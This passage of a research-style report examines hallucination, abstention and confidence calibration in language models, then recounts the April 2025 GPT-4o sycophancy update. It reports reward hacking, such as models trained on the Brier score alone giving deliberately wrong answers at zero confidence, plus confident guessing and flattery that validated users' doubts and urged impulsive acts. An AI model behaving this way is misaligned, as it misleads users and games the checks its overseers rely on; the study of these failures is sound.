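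The 30% figure is only illustrative. GPT-5-thinking-mini abstained more often than that, but on a test full of obscure questions, such as when a nineteenth-century Mexican politician was vice president. The model would abstain far less often for people who want help with an email.

Experiments on how people respond to confidence support part of the objection. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, cite studies by Kim and colleagues and by Zhou and colleagues as evidence that people tend to act on a wrong answer if it sounds confident and double-check a right one if it sounds hesitant. Users therefore have to do some extra checking when an answer is hesitant, even if it is right. But the same finding implies that confident errors do more harm, because people are less likely to catch them. We can't tell from it whether anyone would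 switch to a rival chatbot.

The company may also notice unanswered questions more easily than wrong answers. Users know at once when a model has declined to answer, and may complain or leave. They may not discover for months that a date or dosage was wrong, and may never connect the mistake with the chatbot. If a company judges its product by how often people return, it will probably give too much weight to unanswered questions and too little to errors.

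Xing also objects that a model needs more computing power to work out how certain it is than to guess, and that cheaper chips would lower the cost of both, but working out certainty would still cost more. The check in the *Nature* experiment does need more computing power, because it requires two answers and a comparison. By Leike's measure, its alignment tax is more than 100%.

OpenAI replies that calibration takes much less computation than accuracy. A small model that knows no Māori can decline a question in Māori, while a model that knows a little has to judge whether it knows enough. Some evidence suggests that models already have a usable sense of their own uncertainty. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) found that GPT-4o's internal confidence predicted whether it would abstain far better than the difficulty of the question did, and that a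 rise of 0.1 in confidence lowered the chance of abstaining by about 12 percentage points. If developers can train models to use this signal well, a single attempt at each question may be enough.

A program can respond to a model's abstention by searching the web or passing the question to a larger model, but a confident wrong answer would not trigger either step.

### Benchmarks that penalise errors

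The testing company Artificial Analysis introduced a benchmark of this kind in November 2025. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, describe 6,000 questions on 42 subjects, including law, health and software. The prompt tells the model that abstaining is better than giving a wrong answer, and the score is

100 × (right answers − wrong answers) ÷ all questions

This benchmark sets k at 1, so a model should answer when it is more than 50% confident. A program that never answered would have scored zero and come fourth, because only three of the first 36 models scored above zero. The researchers acknowledge this weakness, but no model came close to exploiting it, since even the most cautious attempted 42% of the questions.

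They also report a hallucination rate, which is the share of wrong answers among all the questions that a model didn't get right. The table shows models that led on accuracy or on the penalised score at different times. Where Artificial Analysis's published figures didn't include the number of wrong answers or the hallucination rate, these follow from the others:

| Model | Right | Wrong | Score | Hallucination rate |
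|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 36% | 31% | 5 | 49% |
| GPT-5 | 39% | 49% | −10 | 81% |
| GPT-5.5 | 57% | 37% | 20 | 86% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 67% | 24% | 43 | 73% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | 12% | 67 | 57% |

The penalty changes the rankings. In 2025, GPT-5 tied for the highest accuracy but had a much lower penalised score than Claude 4.1 Opus. In Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* rankings, GPT-5.5 later led on accuracy but came third on the penalised score, behind Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and Claude Opus 4.7.

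The table also suggests that scores have risen mainly because models know more. Fable 5.2, the current leader in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, answers wrongly instead of abstaining on more than half of the questions it doesn't get right, a higher rate than Claude 4.1 Opus had a year earlier. (Version 1.1 dropped questions that had become too easy, so the last row isn't strictly comparable.) A penalty of 1 is also mild. If a wrong answer lost nine times as many points as a right answer earned, Fable 5.2 would score 79 − 9 × 12 = −29, though it might abstain more if the prompt stated that penalty.

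The hallucination rate is no better as a single measure of usefulness, because a model that can answer very few questions correctly can still get a low rate by declining nearly all of them. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Argon have the lowest rates on the current version, at 4%, but a tiny model, LFM3-1.7B, is third with 8%.

Accuracy and caution can improve together from one model to the next. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that when OpenAI replaced GPT-5.6 Sol with GPT-6 Astra, the hallucination rate fell from 92% to 51% and accuracy rose by 4 points. Both could improve because Astra is a stronger model, which shifted the trade-off between them. Astra would probably still have got a few more questions right if it had guessed as freely as Sol did.

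Scoring that penalises wrong answers has begun to reach the headline rankings that Kalai and colleagues want to change. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that version 4.0 of Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index replaced three older tests with a set that included AA-Omniscience, which uses this kind of scoring. The effect on developers has been uneven. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 ranked first in the index even though it answered more often when unsure, which raised its hallucination rate to 50%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5*.

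OpenAI now includes a hallucination rate in its launch announcements, but it chooses how to measure that rate. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics amid rare delay* (2026) reports that Astra's rate fell from 4.2% to 2% within hours of the post's publication, and Sol's from 12.2% to 9.4%. OpenAI described the changes as fixes. Artificial Analysis measured much higher rates, 51% and 92%, so a customer can't compare models across the two sources.

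Developers publish even less about calibration itself. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense looked at the technical reports for nine recent model families and found dozens of benchmark scores but no measure of calibration. They propose reporting a calibration measure beside every accuracy score, which would be easy for tests with clear right answers.

### When abstaining makes a model more useful

A comparison in the *Nature* paper isolates the effect of abstention by running the same model with and without an instruction to guess. By default, GPT-5-mini got 16.0% of the SimpleQA questions right and 20.8% wrong, and abstained on the rest. When prompted to guess, it got 21.8% right and 76.7% wrong. Guessing added 5.8 right answers and 55.9 wrong ones per 100 questions. The extra right answers moved its accuracy from below o4-mini's to above it.

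Whether the extra answers help depends on what an error costs the user, again measured in right answers:

| Cost of an error | Score by default | Score when told to guess | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16.0 | 21.8 | Guess |
| 0.05 | 15.0 | 18.0 | Guess |
| 0.5 | 5.6 | −16.6 | Abstain when unsure |
| 1 | −4.8 | −54.9 | Don't ask this model |

Guessing is better only if a wrong answer does less than about a tenth as much harm as a right answer does good. That may be the case for someone trying to remember the name of a film, who will recognise the right title and can ignore the wrong ones. It is not the case for a pharmacist checking a dose, who would do better to use a reference book on questions this hard.

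With right-or-wrong grading, the developer gets credit for the 5.8 extra right answers per 100 questions, while users have to deal with the 55.9 extra errors. A single instruction reduced GPT-5-mini's abstentions from 63.2% to 1.5%, so the developer can let users control how much the model guesses instead of choosing one level of caution for everyone. This requires users to know how serious a mistake would be for them.

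## Training models to state accurate confidence

OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 showed that post-training worsened the model's calibration. After pretraining, the probability GPT-4 gave to an option on a multiple-choice test closely matched how often that option was right. After post-training, which included RLHF, the match was much poorer. Poor calibration makes it harder to determine when a model should abstain. Researchers have since tried to train models to report their confidence accurately, and measured whether this training makes the models worse at answering questions.

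### Why post-training makes models overconfident

*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) compares three versions of Mistral-7B, a small open model. The first had only pretraining, the second had also learned to imitate example answers, and the third had then learned from pairs of better and worse answers. The first two were better calibrated than the third, which was significantly miscalibrated. According to the paper, text prediction and imitation penalise a model for getting probabilities wrong, but training on preferences between answers does not. In text prediction, for example, if a sentence continues in a certain way 70% of the time, a model gets the lowest loss by giving that continuation a probability of 70%.

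Rewarding only correct answers can make a model look more certain than it is. Suppose one answer has a 60% chance of being right and another has a 40% chance. If the model gives each answer in proportion to its chance, it will be right 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52% of the time. If it always gives the first answer, it will be right 60% of the time. Training therefore pushes the model to repeat the first answer, and anyone who judges its confidence by its consistency will think it is certain.

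Asking a model for its confidence doesn't train it to report that confidence accurately if the reward depends only on whether the answer is right. With 1 point for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, a model that is right 60% of the time earns 0.6 points on average whether it reports 60% confidence or 100%.

### The Brier score

A proper scoring rule is a way of grading forecasts under which a forecaster can expect the best score by stating the true probability. The best-known example is the Brier score, which dates from a 1950 paper on checking weather forecasts:

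Brier score = (q − c)²

Here q is the stated confidence, from 0 to 1, and c is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Lower scores are better. For an answer with a 70% chance of being right, the scores are:

| Stated confidence | Score if right | Score if wrong | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 70% | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.21 |
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.25 |
| 100% | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.30 |

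In general, if the chance of being right is p,

average Brier score = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

The first term is zero when the model states its true chance of being right. The second term depends only on how uncertain the answer is, so changing q can't reduce it.

The Brier score also avoids a weakness of expected calibration error. In the earlier example of two models that each got six of ten questions right, the less useful model had the better calibration error but the worse Brier score (0.24 against 0.17).

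However, the Brier score has a serious flaw as a training reward. If a model states its confidence accurately, its expected score is 0.21 for an answer with a 70% chance of being right, but zero for an answer that is certainly wrong. A model rewarded only for a low Brier score therefore does better by giving an answer it knows is wrong and reporting 0% confidence.

Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) showed in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* that this happens in practice. They trained a small model, Qwen 2.5 3B, on maths problems. It solved 95% of the easy ones when trained with a reward for correctness, but 0.03% when trained with the Brier score alone. Models trained on rewards with this flaw sometimes answered "Unknown" with a confidence of 0.

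### Rewarding correctness and calibration together

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, proposed adding the two rewards together. They call the method RLCR, for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards:

reward = c − (q − c)²

The average of c is p, so the average reward is

p − (q − p)² − p(1 − p) = p² − (q − p)²

For any answer, the model's expected reward is highest when its stated confidence, q, equals the answer's chance of being right, p. The expected reward is then p², which rises with p, so the model should also choose the answer most likely to be right. In theory, then, accuracy and calibration don't conflict. For example, the expected reward is 0.49 for an answer with a 70% chance of being right, 0.09 for one with a 30% chance, and zero for one that is certainly wrong.

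The result depends on the weight of the penalty. If the Brier score counts double, an honest model earns p − 2p(1 − p) = p(2p − 1), which is negative whenever p is below 50%. A deliberately wrong answer at 0% confidence earns zero, so it beats an honest attempt at any question the model would probably get wrong. Tan and colleagues tried both weights on questions that came with some of their source documents removed. The accuracies were:

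| Reward | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| Correctness minus Brier score | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Correctness minus twice the Brier score | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |

As the formula predicts, doubling the penalty reduced accuracy most on hard questions, where the model lost more than half of its right answers. Accuracy fell to almost zero on a set of difficult maths problems, but only slightly on an easier set. With the undoubled penalty, accuracy on the difficult problems fell by only 1 to 2 points.

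### Results on familiar and unfamiliar questions

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on questions that required combining facts from several paragraphs, some of which they had removed. They then tested it on similar questions and on six other sets, including trivia, science and maths:

| Training | Accuracy, familiar | Calibration error, familiar | Accuracy, unfamiliar | Calibration error, unfamiliar |
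|---|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond pretraining | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

RLCR lowered accuracy by about one percentage point on familiar questions and raised it by two on unfamiliar ones. When the training used maths instead, accuracy fell by 0.2 points on maths and 1.6 on unfamiliar questions. These are small losses for such a large improvement in calibration. But a calibration error of 0.21 means that confidence and accuracy still differed by 21 percentage points on average, so the stated figure isn't reliable for a new kind of question.

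The model also wrote more because it discussed its uncertainty before stating a confidence. Its average output on familiar questions rose from 92 tokens to 249. When the researchers told it to skip the discussion, it used 113 tokens, about a quarter more than the original 92, and kept most of the benefit, with a calibration error of 0.09.

In *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (May 2026), Yu, Niu and colleagues found a larger loss of accuracy. They sample several answers to each question and measure confidence by how far the answers agree in meaning, rather than asking the model to state a number. Confidence is 100% if all the answers agree and 50% if they divide evenly between two meanings. During training, a right answer earns the usual reward plus extra for agreeing with the other answers to the same question, while a wrong answer earns extra for disagreeing with them.

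They trained three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on one set of questions and tested them on that set and three others. The table gives the average change relative to the original models:

| Training | Accuracy, familiar | Calibration error, familiar | Accuracy, unfamiliar | Calibration error, unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | +32.1% | −5.2% | +0.3% | +9.0% |
| RLCR | +20.8% | −26.7% | −2.5% | −2.4% |
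| Semantic reward | +22.7% | −63.8% | −1.1% | −31.1% |

On familiar questions, the semantic reward kept about 70% of the accuracy gained by training on correctness alone. Accuracy was lower with the semantic reward by 3.8 percentage points in Llama, 1.1 in Qwen and 0.8 in Mistral. These differences look larger as percentages because the models started with accuracies of only 19% to 25%. On unfamiliar questions, training on correctness alone hardly improved accuracy and made calibration worse, so there was little accuracy gain to lose.

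In this study, RLCR's confidence also separated right answers from wrong ones less well than the original models' did. For Llama, its average AUC (here the chance that a question the model gets right receives higher confidence than one it gets wrong) was 0.70, compared with 0.75 for the original model and 0.83 with the semantic reward. The comparison isn't entirely fair to it, because RLCR states one number after one answer, while the other two figures come from 16 sampled answers. Damani and colleagues found that RLCR improved this measure when every model had to state its confidence.

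### Why accuracy can still fall

Arora, Liu and colleagues reported in *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (October 2026) that accuracy can peak early in RLCR training. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model on maths problems for 1,000 steps. Its accuracy on AIME, a hard competition for school students, peaked at around step 400 and then fell, while its Brier score generally kept improving. They chose the step-800 version for testing because it had the highest combined reward on an easier set of problems. A developer who chose a version to release in the same way would have released one that had already lost some accuracy on AIME.

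This doesn't contradict the proof, which identifies the best possible behaviour but doesn't guarantee that training will reach it. One reason may be the reward. A right answer earns 1 − (1 − q)² and a wrong one earns −q², a difference of 2q. Being right is worth 1.8 points more than being wrong at 90% confidence, but only 0.2 points more at 10%, compared with a full point when training rewards correctness alone. So the incentive to find the right answer is weakest on the questions that are hardest for the model, and it disappears at 0% confidence. Arora and colleagues also trained a smaller model that only stated confidences of 0, 10% or 20%, so a right answer never earned it more than 0.4 points extra.

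The semantic reward has a similar weakness. If one of eight sampled answers is right and the other seven are wrong in different ways, the right answer gets no credit for agreement and each wrong one gets full credit for disagreement. When Yu and colleagues trained on this part of the reward alone, accuracy fell to about 3%. In the full method, the right answer also gets 1 point for correctness, so it scores higher than the wrong ones as long as the weight on agreement is below 1. But that weight rises from 0.8 to 1.2 during training, so by the end a lone right answer scores lower than the wrong ones. This may explain part of the lost accuracy.

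Damani and colleagues tried a version of RLCR in which the model first learned to imitate 500 examples of careful reasoning about uncertainty. The resulting model was the best calibrated of their maths models, but its accuracy on unfamiliar questions fell to 43.8%, from 47.8% before any of this training. They suspect catastrophic forgetting, in which a model loses earlier abilities as it learns new ones.

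Sometimes the calibration reward has no effect. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) describes several attempts to train a 14-billion-parameter model with a reward like RLCR's. In the longest run, average stated confidence stayed between 91% and 93% while accuracy varied between 69% and 81%. The reward for correcting this overconfidence is small. If every answer had a 76% chance of being right, lowering the stated confidence from 92% to 76% would raise the average reward by only 0.16², or about 0.026 points. The researchers had tuned these runs only lightly. They got a calibration error of 0.031 with supervised training instead.

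### Methods that claim little or no loss

Several later methods try to keep the calibration and recover the accuracy. Lee and Lee (2026), in *RL-ARC*, have the model state two confidences, one in its reasoning and one in its answer. They start from RLCR's reward and subtract a further penalty. If the answer is right, the penalty grows with the gap between the two confidences, and if the answer is wrong, it grows with the model's confidence in its reasoning. They trained three models on maths, with these results on maths tests:

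| Model | Method | Accuracy compared with correctness-only training | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | RLCR | −2.0 points | 0.22 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | RL-ARC | −0.3 points | 0.18 |
| Qwen3-8B | RLCR | −0.6 points | 0.16 |
| Qwen3-8B | RL-ARC | −0.5 points | 0.15 |
| Llama-8B (distilled from DeepSeek-R1) | RLCR | −7.4 points | 0.29 |
| Llama-8B (distilled from DeepSeek-R1) | RL-ARC | −2.8 points | 0.25 |

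Correctness-only training left models with calibration errors of 0.32 to 0.40. RL-ARC did better than RLCR on both measures in all three models, though a loss of 2.8 points isn't negligible. On unfamiliar questions, RL-ARC's accuracy was slightly below that of correctness-only training for one model and 3 to 4 points above it for the other two.

*Scaling with Confidence* (Yang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) presents C3RL, a method that adjusts rewards by how hard each question is. Before training, the original model answers every question ten times. C3RL then gives a bonus for solving a question the original model always got wrong and a penalty for failing one it always got right, which discourages deliberate mistakes. It also rewards confidence above 5 out of 10 on right answers and 5 or below on wrong ones.

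After training with the calibration reward, Qwen2.5VL-7B averaged 64.5% accuracy on text questions, compared with 65.3% after correctness-only training, and its calibration error fell from 0.300 to 0.107. Llama-3.2-3B was slightly more accurate than after correctness-only training (50.1% against 48.9%), but RLCR gave a lower calibration error (0.112 against 0.159). The calibration reward isn't a proper scoring rule. A right answer earns the same reward at a stated confidence of 6 out of 10 as at 10 out of 10, so the model has no direct incentive to distinguish between them.

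Arora and colleagues train the model to act on its doubts instead of reporting them. In their method, GracefulRL, a right answer is worth 1 point, an abstention c points and an error nothing. Simply training on these points often fails. In a maze where the model could head for the goal or an easy safe square, every value of c from 0.3 upwards made it go to the safe square every time. Once a model nearly always abstains, it makes too few attempts to learn that some of them would succeed. GracefulRL therefore maximises

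(1 − c) × log(chance of a right answer) + c × log(1 − chance of an error)

As the chance of a right answer approaches zero, its logarithm falls without limit, so training keeps pushing the model to try.

Arora and colleagues trained one model at five levels of caution, selected by a sentence in the prompt. On AIME, when the model moved from the boldest level to the most cautious, the share of problems it got wrong fell from 79.1% to 8.9%, and the share it got right fell by 3.1 percentage points. It had solved at most 21% of the problems at the boldest level, so it lost about one right answer in seven, but it avoided about 23 errors for each right answer it lost. In Minesweeper, where a wrong move ends the game, the middle of three levels of caution raised the share of games won from 67.4% to 77.4%. Arora and colleagues suggest that safer moves left the board easier to finish.

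### Spending compute on doubtful answers

A common way to improve accuracy is to sample many answers to a question and take the most frequent one. If the model's confidence is informative, each answer's vote can be weighted by it. Suppose three samples give one answer at 30% confidence each, and two give another at 80%. The second answer wins by 1.6 to 0.9, although fewer samples gave it. Damani and colleagues found that weighted voting with RLCR was more accurate than unweighted voting.

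Confidence can also determine how many samples to take. Yang and colleagues add up the confidence behind each answer and stop sampling once the leading answer is far enough ahead of the next. If every sample so far agrees and their confidences add up to s, the rule calculates

certainty = 1 − 0.5^(s + 1)

If the program stops at 95% certainty, four matching answers at 90% confidence are enough, because s is then 3.6, which gives a certainty of 96%. At 30% confidence, it would need twelve matching answers. The program therefore uses little computing power on easy questions and more on doubtful ones.

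The researchers compared this rule with an older one that counts matching answers and ignores confidence. They adjusted both to match the accuracy of a simple vote among 64 samples, which took the following average number of samples:

| Questions | Simple vote | Stop by counting | Stop by confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar to the training questions | 64 | 13.7 | 10.9 |
| Other text questions | 64 | 12.9 | 5.2 |
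| Questions with images | 64 | 15.2 | 7.1 |

Yang and colleagues emphasise the largest saving, a factor of 12.33 over the simple vote. The comparison with counting better shows what confidence adds, and the saving in that comparison is a factor of 1.3 to 2.5. The extra samples went to the questions where they helped. On questions where the rule stopped within four samples, continuing to 64 samples changed accuracy by less than 0.2%, while on the rest, doing so raised accuracy from 49.0% to 54.5%.

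Confidence added little when the rule was applied to the original model, so the saving depends on the calibration training. That training could be worthwhile for a company that already samples many answers per question, since it lowered accuracy on text questions by less than one point. With fewer than eight samples, the rule was not considerably better than counting, and a customer who takes only one answer saves nothing.

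## The GPT-4o update that flattered users

Calibration training rewards a model according to whether its answers are right. In April 2025, OpenAI added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the rewards for an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. Users give these ratings without having the correct answers to check against. The updated model showed what researchers call sycophancy, flattering users and agreeing with them so freely that OpenAI withdrew it within days.

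### What changed in training

OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals at once, covering correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answers. Their relative weights shape what the model learns. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the April update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including the thumbs signal, better use of memory and fresher data. The company believes that together these changes weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

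Some made-up scores show how this can happen. A user asks about a weak business plan, and training compares two replies:

| Reply | Main reward | User rating | Total if ratings count for 20% | Total if ratings count for 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Points out the flaw | 8 | 4 | 7.2 | 6.4 |
| Praises the plan | 6 | 9 | 6.6 | 7.2 |

Doubling the weight on ratings makes praise the higher-scoring reply, so training now makes it more common.

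Better prediction of users' ratings would not solve this. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) treats sycophancy as a feature of the preferences themselves, so a reward model that predicted them perfectly would still reward flattery, and reinforcement learning would amplify it. The paper assumes unlimited data and perfect optimisation, and its proposed correction to the reward is still theoretical.

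OpenAI had relied on users' preferences before. The Wall Street Journal's *Sam Altman's Sprint to Correct OpenAI's Direction and Fend Off Google*, as quoted by ziyunli, reported that the original GPT-4o had learned from head-to-head comparisons that ChatGPT showed users millions of times a day. In internal tests, early versions trained heavily on these signals were not much better at science or reasoning. But users liked the model, so engineers kept using the signals despite warnings from some staff. By the measures OpenAI had, the model had become more useful without becoming much more capable.

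### What the tests showed

OpenAI made many candidate versions of the April update and kept the handful that scored highest on intelligence and safety, according to *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. The company then ran A/B tests, giving different versions to small groups of users and comparing the results. Four employees said users preferred the replies of one version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to return to it daily.

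Staff also tried the model by hand, in what OpenAI calls a "vibe check". OpenAI reports that some expert testers thought its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in this testing. But a member of the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone told the Times that the team had found that HH felt off and was too eager to validate users and keep them talking. Three employees said the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy. Both accounts could be accurate if the channel was not part of the formal review. If the employees are right, though, OpenAI had a specific warning before the release.

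### Release and withdrawal

OpenAI finished releasing HH on Friday, April 25, and users complained at once. When one mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, ChatGPT replied that it "has potential". More worryingly, OpenAI also found that the model validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

Late on Sunday, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that accompany each conversation, to reduce the flattery quickly. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version of GPT‑4o, which took about 24 hours. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

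The restored version, GG, dated from late March and was also sycophantic, though less absurdly. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI did not want to restore an earlier version because it would have lost GG's gains in maths, science and coding. In Leike's terms, that loss would have been the performance tax on a less sycophantic model.

### How flattery affects calibration and control

Like stated confidence, a chatbot's approval is useful only if it varies with quality. If a model confidently endorses all ten of a user's plans when only three are good, it is right 30% of the time and doesn't help the user choose.

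The flattery was also a failure of control. OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, already required the assistant to help users and not flatter them, as Fortune pointed out. For InstructGPT, OpenAI had chosen and instructed the contractors whose judgements it used. But the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings came from any user who chose to give them, so users as a group changed the model's character without any of them deciding to.

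OpenAI staff identified the likely cause after the release by reviewing the components of the model's training, and the company called its explanation an early assessment. Nobody appears to have found the problem by examining the model's internals.

### An experiment on rewarding agreement

*Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* (Sahoo, 2026) directly tested whether rewarding agreement damages calibration. Each training prompt gave Qwen3-8B a trivia question, a wrong answer and a request to agree with that answer. Agreeing earned 1 point, contradicting the user lost 1, and any other reply earned 0.2. Confident words such as "definitely" earned up to 0.5 more. Sahoo trained a second copy of the model on the correct answers to the same 3,000 questions to show the effect of further training alone.

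All three versions then answered 1,000 multiple-choice questions. Sahoo took the probability a model gave to its chosen option as its confidence. Sahoo also used 200 of the questions to fit a correction to each model's probabilities, and tested that on the other 800:

| Model | Accuracy | Calibration error | Calibration error after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 55.6% | 0.097 | 0.060 |
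| Trained on correct answers | 53.9% | 0.099 | 0.037 |
| Rewarded for agreeing | 54.9% | 0.103 | 0.042 |

The experiment found no clear effect, despite the "collapse" in the paper's title. The calibration error rose by 0.006, and chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about 38% of the time. After correction, the sycophantic model was better calibrated than the original.

The training may have been too weak. Before training, Qwen3-8B corrected the wrong answer in two of three sample prompts, and Sahoo thinks this resistance limited the reward's effect. The test was also weak because its questions contained no user opinion for the model to agree with.

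That can make a large difference, as Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, found when they gave OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini different instructions about how agreeable to be. They tested each version on ordinary exam questions, and on questions where a simulated user kept arguing for a wrong answer:

| Instructions | Accuracy, ordinary questions | Accuracy, under pressure |
|---|---|---|
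| Put accuracy before agreement | 53.0% | 81.9% |
| None | 54.3% | 59.6% |
| Be supportive, criticise gently | 53.6% | 44.7% |
| Agree even at the expense of accuracy | 53.6% | 8.7% |

The two columns come from different sets of questions, so only the differences within each column matter. On ordinary questions, the most sycophantic version looked normal. Naveed and Fain measured accuracy, not calibration, but their result suggests that Sahoo's experiment needs repeating with test questions that include a user's mistaken opinion.

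### Whether people prefer flattering answers

The trial users who preferred HH were probably not unusual. In one of three experiments in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026), 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that either endorsed or disapproved of what they had done. The endorsed group felt 25% more in the right and were 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The effects were larger when people imagined themselves in someone else's conflict.

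The experiments had 2,405 participants in total. People rated the flattering answers 9% to 15% higher in quality, trusted the flattering chatbot more, and were about 13% more inclined to use it again. A company that looked only at ratings and return visits would therefore have chosen the version that left people worse at judging their own conduct.

Cheng and colleagues compared approval with disapproval and had no neutral condition, so people may have been marking down criticism more than rewarding praise. Naveed and Fain's results fit that reading. They had 200 people discuss policy questions, such as a four-day working week, with one of their four versions. People rated their satisfaction with the accuracy-first version 3.76 out of 5 on average, against 4.41 for the version with no special instructions. The two sycophantic versions scored no higher than the one with no instructions. If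 this holds more widely, adding flattery to an already agreeable model gains a developer little approval, although removing the flattery it already has loses some.

Naveed and Fain could not separate agreement from tone, so a model that disagreed more gracefully might have lost less. In a second study, 198 people used the same four versions to improve their own emails, and the quality of the final emails did not differ detectably between versions.

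Agreement can also mislead someone who reasons perfectly well. Suppose 50 people think a coin is fair, 50 think it favours heads, and a chatbot invents tosses to fit each person's belief. If they take the tosses as real, nearly all of them end up almost certain, and half are still wrong. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) proves more generally that each such person becomes more confident but, on average, they get no closer to the truth.

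They then tested the idea on 557 people, who had to guess the rule behind the numbers 2, 4, 6. The rule was that all three numbers were even. Someone who guesses "numbers going up by two" learns nothing from seeing 8, 10, 12, because that fits both rules. Of the people shown random examples that fit the true rule, 29.5% found it, compared with 5.9% of those for whom OpenAI's GPT-5.1 chose examples in its ordinary way. Confidence in the GPT-5.1 group rose about as much as when the researchers told the model to confirm people's guesses. A number puzzle is very different from a personal crisis, but here the users' own calibration got worse, which no test of the model alone would detect.

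### The decision to release

OpenAI's safety tests could block a release, but they mostly covered direct harm by malicious users and answers on high-stakes subjects such as suicide. The company used its tests of hallucination and deception more to track progress than to stop a launch. It had no sycophancy test in its release process, although Anthropic had developed one in 2022. OpenAI therefore had to weigh its testers' impressions against good scores and a successful trial. It launched because of the positive signals from users, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

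OpenAI had a reasonable case for launching, because these testers had no measurements and a company that stops an update whenever a few testers feel uneasy will stop many good ones. But the trial could not show whether the testers were right. They thought the model was too eager to please, and such a model will probably do well in a trial that measures whether users are pleased. OpenAI had used the same kind of evidence to train the model and to approve it, so the trial was biased in the same way as the training it was meant to check.

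Trials of this kind are also poor at finding rare harm. OpenAI later estimated that 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania in their conversations. At that rate, a trial with 10,000 users would include about seven such people, and their ratings would barely change the average.

The missing measurement would have been simple to make. A tester can ask a model for feedback on the same poem twice, adding "I really like this" the second time, and check whether the feedback becomes more positive. When Naveed and Fain ran a test like this on GPT-5.4-mini without special instructions, the feedback given after the remark was more positive in 94.7% of the comparisons that were not ties. A model unaffected by the remark would score about 50%. Such a test adds very little work to development, and the delay would probably have been short compared with the time OpenAI then spent undoing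 the release.

### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI promised to consider blocking a launch over problems with hallucination, deception, reliability or personality, even when the A/B results looked good and the only evidence of a problem was testers' judgement. It also promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process, let volunteers try some updates early, and give more weight to long-term satisfaction. On paper, these changes address the failure well because they let testers' judgement overrule A/B results.

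GPT-5, which became the default model in August 2025, was less validating than GPT-4o and pushed back against delusional thinking. Psychiatrists at Stanford and Common Sense Media found it better at detecting mental health problems, though it still missed harmful patterns that developed over long conversations. OpenAI replied that it had made its safeguards more reliable in such conversations.

Some users found GPT-5 cold. In October, Altman said the company had mitigated the serious mental health issues, and OpenAI let customers choose a friendlier personality. Hill and Valentino-DeVries reported that in the same month Nick Turley, who runs ChatGPT, told staff that the safer version was not connecting with users, and linked to a memo whose goals included raising daily users by 5% by the end of the year. The company's spokesperson told them that OpenAI tracks return visits because they are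 a sign of how useful people find ChatGPT. Return visits are partly a sign of usefulness, but people in the experiments by Cheng and colleagues also wanted to return to a chatbot that had misled them about their own behaviour.

Later OpenAI models are still agreeable by default. In Naveed and Fain's tests, GPT-5.4-mini chose between two answers and picked the one that matched the user's stated view 72% to 80% of the time, while a neutral model would pick it 50% of the time. They tested the model without ChatGPT's own instructions, so ChatGPT may behave differently. Claude has a milder version of the problem by Anthropic's own measure. According to figures quoted by Willison, Anthropic's classifier found sycophancy in 9% of conversations where people asked Claude for personal guidance, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality.

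The Times also found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, three of whom died. HH was available for only a few days, so it can't explain most of these cases, but GG and other versions of GPT-4o were in use for months. Newsroom America's *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) reports that eight US states sued OpenAI in October 2026, alleging that it engineered ChatGPT to be agreeable and then abused users' trust. OpenAI answered that no system can be perfect and that it has protections for teenagers that many rivals lack. The courts have not yet tested these claims. The published evidence on the April update suggests that the flattery was somewhere between deliberate and accidental. OpenAI's rules forbade flattery, but the company chose a reward and a release test that both favoured it.

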